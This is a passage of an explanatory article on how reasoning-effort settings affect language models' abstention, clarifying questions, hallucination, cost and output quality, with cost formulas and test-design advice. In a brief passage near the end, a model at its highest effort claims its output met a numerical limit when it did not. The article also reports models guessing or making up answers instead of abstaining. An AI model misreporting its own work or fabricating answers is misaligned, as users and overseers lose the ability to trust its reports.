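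Fan and colleagues then had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning for doubts that the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt on 95.5% of the faulty GSM8K problems, on average at about the second step. It abstained on only 16.5% of the problems, so it answered at least 83% of those it had doubted. Typically, the models reread the question, tried out assumptions about the missing number and repeated earlier checks.

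When a model expresses doubt in its reasoning, it hasn't always found a real gap in the question. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found expressions of uncertainty in 25% to 85% of thinking models' responses to ordinary benchmark questions, compared with 4% to 28% for similar models without thinking. But DeepSeek-R1 did express more doubt when a problem was faulty. It used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response on faulty problems and four times on the originals. After adjusting for the longer responses, these words were still four times as frequent on the faulty problems.

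*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It compared reasoning and instruct versions from six model families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruct models were better at abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning. The study also tested 83 people, who abstained more accurately than the reasoning models and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

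### Does reasoning lead to more clarifying questions?

Models without a reasoning mode rarely ask for clarification either. Su and Cardie tested ten older chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but this overstates their ability to detect ambiguity because they also flagged many clear questions. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most likely to request clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made the models ask even less often.

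The most direct comparison of how often a model asks clarifying questions with and without reasoning found almost no difference. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks. At each turn, a model could either ask one question or submit its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model they tested in both modes, asked an average of 0.29 questions per task without reasoning and 0.24 with it, although the tasks needed about 1.65. With reasoning, it solved slightly more of the complete tasks (50.0% instead of 48.8%) but fewer of the incomplete ones (34.3% instead of 38.2%). These differences are small, and results from one model are weak evidence about others.

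Newer models also ask few questions when they search the web, even at high effort. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 211 search tasks, using the highest effort setting for models where it was adjustable. Each task had an average of about 2.2 points where the request was ambiguous or factually wrong, but without a prompt to look out for ambiguity, no model averaged more than 0.84 questions per task. Models often kept searching instead of asking, which led to lower success rates than guessing. These results don't show whether models would ask more or fewer questions at lower effort.

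A model may not need to ask a clarifying question if its answer covers every reading of the user's question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better on ambiguous questions by answering directly, with more than minimal reasoning, than by using any of the question-asking methods tested. One of the questions was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Naming both actors takes one sentence and saves the user a reply. Covering every reading works less well when a question has dozens of them.

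### Guessing at different effort settings

*HalluWorld* gives the clearest figures for the same model at several reasoning settings. Its questions are about a simulated world whose true state is known, so software can identify made-up answers. The table shows the share of made-up answers overall and in the benchmark's "uncertainty" category. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, "none" means the non-thinking version.

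| Model and questions | None | Low | Medium | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5, uncertainty | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, uncertainty | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Reasoning effort made no real difference to GPT-5.5's overall rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by less than a percentage point, largely because its rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% with no thinking to 27.1% at maximum effort. Both models scored so well on the uncertainty questions that reasoning had little room to help.

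Guessing is far more common on difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on questions that do have answers, though a model may not know them. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

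Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort, the lowest of any model. In an October 2026 article, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 11% for it at high effort. That suggests more guessing at higher effort, but the figures come from separate publications and may not be strictly comparable. The choice of model can matter much more than effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates at maximum effort of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

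*HalluHard* (2026) also found that more reasoning effort did not consistently reduce hallucinations. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. The GPT-OSS-20B result is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning often ran past the token limit at medium and high effort.

### Why training favours an answer

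The usual explanation is that training rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for a question or a refusal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing then gets an average reward of 0.05 and asking gets 0, so training favours guessing. Abstaining is also never the right response if every training problem has an answer.

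Human feedback could have a similar effect. Su and Cardie suggest that raters prefer answers that seem immediately useful. Tests can also add to the problem. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced Artificial Analysis' test, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. The test's net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

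The simplest remedy is to tell the model that questions may be faulty. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt describing when to abstain, which increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more unnecessary refusals. Tao and colleagues added a reminder to watch for ambiguity. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of tasks completed correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

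Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training instead. They used GRPO on four small reasoning models, with a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, and rewarded correct abstentions as well as correct answers. Their preferred reward also discourages reasoning after the model has identified the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. The reward is 0.625 if its reasoning continues to sentence 40, and about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. If it instead guesses wrong after 40 sentences, the reward is 0.125.

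They compared this with rewarding correctness alone and with adding an ordinary length penalty:

| Reward | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable | Reasoning tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and stopping at the gap | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

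All three rewards improved abstention. The paper's abstract gives the average gain from the preferred reward as 14.7%, while its results section reports a rise in recall of 0.175. Because rewarding correctness alone also worked, much of the benefit probably came from including unanswerable questions in training. The extra term mainly saved tokens, and it reduced accuracy less than the length penalty did. The same judge model scored responses in training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's scoring tendencies.

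## Choosing a reasoning setting for a step in a pipeline

Extra reasoning can help one step of a pipeline but not another, so a developer should choose a setting for each step. For a step that writes or summarises text, a low setting is usually a sensible start. The best evidence for raising it is a blind comparison of outputs from different settings on the pipeline's own texts.

### The Token Economy Score

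Wani and colleagues, who work at the computer company Lenovo, designed the Token Economy Score to show whether a gain in accuracy justifies the extra tokens:

Token Economy Score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning) / token multiplier

Accuracy is measured in percentage points. A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1. The team treats a score of 1 as breaking even and describes this threshold as a convention that other users can adjust.

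The model scores are based on 151 results from seven benchmarks and cover 27 model configurations, with most of the data from Artificial Analysis. The comparisons were usually between versions of the same model family with and without reasoning. Gemini had no version without reasoning, so it was compared with the best non-reasoning model from any family.

The average score was highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and also above 1 on LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFBench (following instructions). It was low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which the team classes as tests of recall. They conclude that reasoning helps when each step depends on the one before, and that this dependence matters more than the task's difficulty. Seven benchmarks are weak evidence for such a general rule. The team first lists IFBench as a separate kind of task but groups it with the step-by-step tasks in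 the conclusion, which makes the pattern look more consistent.

Raising the effort setting further lowered the score in every case they list:

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Token Economy Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 8.05 → 3.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 1.33 → 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.27 → 0.98 |
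| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.15 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 | 0.68 → 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 | 1.24 → 0.87 |

The falling scores are good evidence of diminishing returns. The two drops in accuracy are weaker evidence that maximum effort does harm, because 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond is about three questions.

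The score can be misleading. A gain of 0.6 points that needs no extra tokens scores 0.6, which is below break-even. A loss of two points scores −1 at twice the tokens but −0.2 at ten times the tokens, so the same loss scores higher when it uses more tokens. The problem is worst for short answers. In the earlier example of a two-token label, where the multiplier is 251, even a rise from 0% to 100% accuracy would score only 0.4.

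For labels, it makes more sense to calculate the cost of each extra correct answer. At $14 per million output tokens, 500 reasoning tokens on each of 1,000 posts cost $7. If accuracy rises by four percentage points, 40 more labels are correct, at 17.5 cents each. A company can compare that with the cost of having a person correct a mistake.

### How much of the bill is reasoning

Wani and colleagues also calculated the Reasoning Cost Share, the cost of the reasoning tokens divided by the total cost of the request. The median across runs with reasoning was 94.7%.

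This figure comes from benchmarks, where the final answer is often very short. The share is lower when the prompt or the answer is long. At GPT-5.2's February 2026 prices, 1,500 reasoning tokens account for 73% of the cost of turning a 2,000-token document into a 300-token summary. For a 50,000-token document, even 6,000 reasoning tokens account for 48%.

Reasoning in one step can also add to the cost of later steps if it is passed on to them. Suppose a five-step pipeline starts with 2,000 tokens of input, and each step passes on everything it receives plus 300 tokens of its own output. The fifth step then receives 3,200 tokens. If each step also passes on 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the fifth receives 9,200. Passing on only the finished output avoids the extra 6,000 tokens.

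Wani and colleagues recommend using reasoning for steps such as planning, calculation, programming and verification, and advise against it for retrieval, routing, formatting and summarising. They did not test any of those simpler steps. The closest benchmark to formatting was IFBench, where reasoning was worthwhile.

### Why the score does not suit writing

Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 0.6 points. If it also made the model write four times as many tokens, the Token Economy Score would be 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, far below break-even.

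An extra point of accuracy means the model gets one more task in 100 right, but an extra point on a writing rubric has no such fixed meaning. A rise of 0.6 on a rubric could mean that every text improved very slightly, or that six texts in 100 improved by ten points each. The number also depends on the scale. If WritingBench reported scores out of 10, the same improvement would be 0.06 points and the Token Economy Score would be 0.015.

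The result of 0.15 therefore shows only that the gain is small on this scale, not that reasoning is a waste of money for writing. To judge that, a developer needs to know how often readers prefer the text written with reasoning, and what that preference is worth.

### Starting low and escalating

When software can check an answer, a pipeline can try low effort first and use high effort only if the check fails. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested this approach, which it calls naïve laddering. The model starts at its lowest reasoning setting and, if the answer is wrong, makes one fresh attempt at its highest.

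Laddering matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting for all eight models on all four benchmarks, but the way the team calculated the results guaranteed this. They used runs they had already completed, and whenever the low-effort attempt failed, they used the recorded high-effort attempt. Laddering could therefore fail only on tasks where high effort failed too.

Laddering reduced costs by a median across models of 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on science questions and 15.5% on software repairs, counting the cost of both attempts. Results were mixed on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's costs fell by 17.4% and its success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 88.3% more with laddering.

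A second attempt helps even at the same effort, so the team compared three policies on the DeepSWE software tasks. In each, the model tries again only if the first attempt fails.

| First attempt, then second | GPT-5.6-sol success | GPT-5.6-sol cost per task | Claude Sonnet 5 success | Claude Sonnet 5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 43.8% | $3.81 |
| low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 | 59.0% | $10.99 |
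| xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 | 64.2% | $17.61 |

Two attempts at xhigh succeeded most often but cost about 60% more than laddering.

Whether laddering saves money depends on how often the first attempt passes. If a low-effort attempt costs L, a high-effort attempt costs H, and the first attempt passes with probability p, the expected cost is L + (1 − p) × H. This is less than H when p is greater than L / H. For the 2,000-token document in the example, a summary costs 0.77 cents without reasoning and 2.87 cents with 1,500 reasoning tokens, so laddering saves money if more than 27% of the first summaries pass. Having a judge model of the same price read the document and the summary adds about 0.4 cents and raises the threshold to 41%.

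### What can replace the check

The savings above depend on having a reliable check, and the effort study acknowledges that many real uses lack one. A story or a summary, for example, has no answer key.

A judge model can be used instead, but a lenient one, like the judge in Yuan and Zhang's summarising study, would hardly ever trigger a second attempt. Asking the judge to compare two versions doesn't help, because the pipeline would have to generate the high-effort version first. Asking it about specific faults, such as a wrong number or a missing condition, would probably work better.

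Even a fairly good judge misses some errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious mistake, and the judge flags 60 of them along with 90 good summaries. The pipeline reruns those 150 summaries, but the other 40 bad ones still get through, as do any reruns that contain mistakes.

Asking a model to check its own work is also risky. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort wrote that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official test, which the low-effort run passed.

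A few lines of code can check exactly whether a label is on the permitted list or a description has 50 words, but not whether the description is good. When an output fails a format check, more reasoning tends to help with word counts but not with rules such as "no commas", for which another low-effort attempt may be better.

When a pipeline produces too many outputs to check, people can review a sample and use it to choose one setting for the whole step. If a reviewer finds serious mistakes in 6 of 200 summaries, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. That is precise enough to identify a step that is failing badly, but not to distinguish between settings with error rates of 3% and 4%.

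A router avoids the need for a check by predicting how much reasoning each request needs. The effort study tested the simplest kind, an instruction before each task for the model to choose the lowest effort that would still solve it. This had no consistent advantage over assigning effort levels at random. A separately trained router might do better, though the classifier that Li and colleagues trained to decide when to reason about formatting rules didn't beat answering directly.

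For subjective tasks, choosing a reasoning setting by predicted difficulty could be a mistake even if the predictions are perfect. A router would probably classify a post that divides annotators as difficult and send it for more reasoning, but Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models lost their advantage on those posts.

Many current models already adjust how much they reason. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models do this by default based on the complexity of the request, and the reasoning setting guides the amount. Adding a separate router to such a model may achieve little.

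### Choosing stocks with more reasoning

*The Price of Thought*, by Jiayi Chen and Guiling Wang, shows one good way to test a reasoning setting when nobody knows the right answer in advance. They had DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. Software then bought the ten highest-rated stocks, bet against the ten lowest-rated, held each position for five days and deducted trading costs. Chen and Wang changed only the reasoning setting, comparing low effort with none (or with minimal for Gemini, which could not switch reasoning off).

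Each model worked from numerical data, from news, and from news with company names removed, which gave nine comparisons. More reasoning changed the scores and the stocks selected but produced no reliable gain in any comparison. The estimated effect was positive in six and negative in three, and every 95% interval included zero. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.06 percentage points a day, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.20.

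Chen and Wang then repeated the same requests on 48 of the days, so that each model had three runs. With company names removed, low reasoning effort changed GPT-5.6 Luna's daily return by +0.06, −0.07 and −0.02 points in the three runs. Someone who had done only one run could have concluded either that reasoning helped or that it hurt. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek's daily return in all three runs, by an average of 0.09 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16). This is one of nine such averages, so a loss this large could be due to chance.

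The wide intervals mean the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Most of the portfolios also lost money at both settings, and if a model can't predict returns at all, reasoning has little to improve. The GPT comparison is particularly weak because the model did so little reasoning. The reported totals work out to about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 stocks for GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, compared with an average of about 22,000 for DeepSeek across its three reasoning settings.

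Reasoning also affected how often the software could use the output. On news with company names, low reasoning effort cut Gemini's invalid responses from 54 to 14 out of 964. With numerical data, it raised GPT's invalid responses from 4 to 14.

In a second finance test, *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models designed trading strategies at several effort settings, and six scored highest at a setting below their maximum. Claude Opus, for example, scored 44.28 at medium and 41.39 at max. Each model had about four settings, so if effort made no difference, the highest setting would come first for about two of the nine models, and it came first for three. The result is therefore no evidence that high effort does harm, but it gives little reason to pay for it.

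### A fair test of two settings

A developer can run a similar test on a writing or summarising step. It needs these parts:

- **One model.** Use the same weights and change only the reasoning setting.
- **Real inputs.** Take a random sample from the pipeline, because models may reason differently on short test prompts.
- **Blind pairs.** Show readers both outputs in random order without saying which is which, and let them choose a tie.
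- **Length.** Record the length of both outputs. If the longer one usually wins, check whether the preference remains among pairs of similar length.
- **Repeated runs.** Run some of the inputs several times at the same setting to see how much the outputs vary by chance.
- **Failures.** Count empty, cut-off or badly formatted outputs as losses. Leaving them out would favour a setting that often fails.
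- **Tokens and delay.** Record both for every call, including the slowest calls, since each one holds up the next step.

Repeated runs do not replace a larger sample of inputs. One output from each of 200 documents is better evidence about the whole pipeline than ten from each of 20, because some documents suit one setting better. Chen and Wang did not count repeated runs as extra trading days. They also decided in advance how large a gain would be worth having, which makes it harder to overvalue a tiny one afterwards.

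Suppose readers compare 200 pairs and prefer the version with reasoning in 110. That is 55%, and the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The 95% interval runs from 48% to 62%, so the result is consistent with a preference for the version with reasoning, no preference, or a slight preference for the version without it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, the developer needs:

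n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. A true preference of 60% needs about 190 pairs, while 52% needs about 4,900. A small test can therefore reveal a large benefit, but it can't show that there is none. If 780 pairs split evenly, the margin of error is ±3.5 points, which would be enough for many companies to choose the cheaper setting.

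The developer can then calculate what the preference costs. If a step writes 100,000 summaries a month and reasoning adds 2.1 cents to each, the extra cost is $2,100. A 55% preference means that readers favour the reasoned version 55,000 times and the other version 45,000 times, a net gain of 10,000 at 21 cents each. That may be worth paying for a legal summary but not for a notification that most people skip.

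### What the providers recommend

The three largest American providers all recommend lower settings for simple tasks, but their specific advice differs. The table draws on Anthropic's *Effort* page, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google Cloud's documentation.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Haiku 5.5 at medium; low for simple requests in high volume | none | low for simple tasks in high volume |
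| Extraction or retrieval | The same as for classification | none for fast retrieval | low for simple tasks in high volume |
| Chat | medium or low with Sonnet 5.5; low with Haiku 5.5 | low | medium by default on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Drafting text | high by default on Sonnet 5.5 | low | medium by default on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Strict instruction following | high with Haiku 5.5 | medium by default | medium by default on Gemini 3.8 Flash |

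OpenAI advises using low effort for drafting, which fits the small gains researchers have measured in writing. But it recommends starting at medium with GPT-6.1 Terra, a model it suggests for drafting and revising text. A developer using that model could reasonably test both settings.

The advice on classification is too broad. Using no reasoning makes sense for simple labels, such as whether a film review is positive, and may be safer for checks where false alarms do serious harm. But reasoning helped most models choose among Huang and Wang's 27 emotion labels. Anthropic's suggestion of medium effort for a small model is plausible for harder labels, especially as its 2025 advice to use low effort for simple classification was for Opus 4.5, a larger model.

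The evidence on extraction, such as copying dates from invoices into a form, is only indirect. In *HalluWorld*, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about facts stated in its input when thinking was on, which suggests that some reasoning could help when a mistake would have serious consequences. But Anthropic warns that max effort on Opus 4.7 can cause overthinking on some tasks with structured output.

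Anthropic's advice to use high effort for strict instructions fits the results on word counts better than the results on single-character rules. But those results come from older and mostly small models, so a developer using Haiku 5.5 should test both kinds of rule again.

Some of the strongest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, and the GPT-6.2 models don't accept `none` as a reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers who used `none` or `minimal` to switch to `low`. Studies that compare reasoning on and off therefore can't settle which setting to use on these models, because developers need to know whether `low` is good enough. A developer who wants no reasoning can use a model that still allows it, such as GPT-6 Luna or Haiku 5.5.

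Limiting output tokens is a poor way to reduce reasoning. Google warns that a model may reach the limit before it finishes reasoning and return a cut-off or empty answer, while the user still pays for the tokens. It recommends lowering the thinking level instead. The effort setting is also a poor way to control answer length. Anthropic reports that changing the setting barely affects the length of Fable 5.2's replies and recommends asking for the desired length in the prompt.

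When a pipeline step produces text, the output may need a check for shorthand left over from the model's reasoning. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry such shorthand into its final answer on longer tasks, and suggests telling the model to write the answer afresh for its reader.

Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to test settings on their own tasks. Anthropic recommends retesting the whole range for each new model, because the same label can produce a different amount of thinking. For developers moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a smaller test, comparing the current setting with the one below it. The smaller test is practical for open-ended work, because each extra setting in a blind test could need hundreds more pairs.
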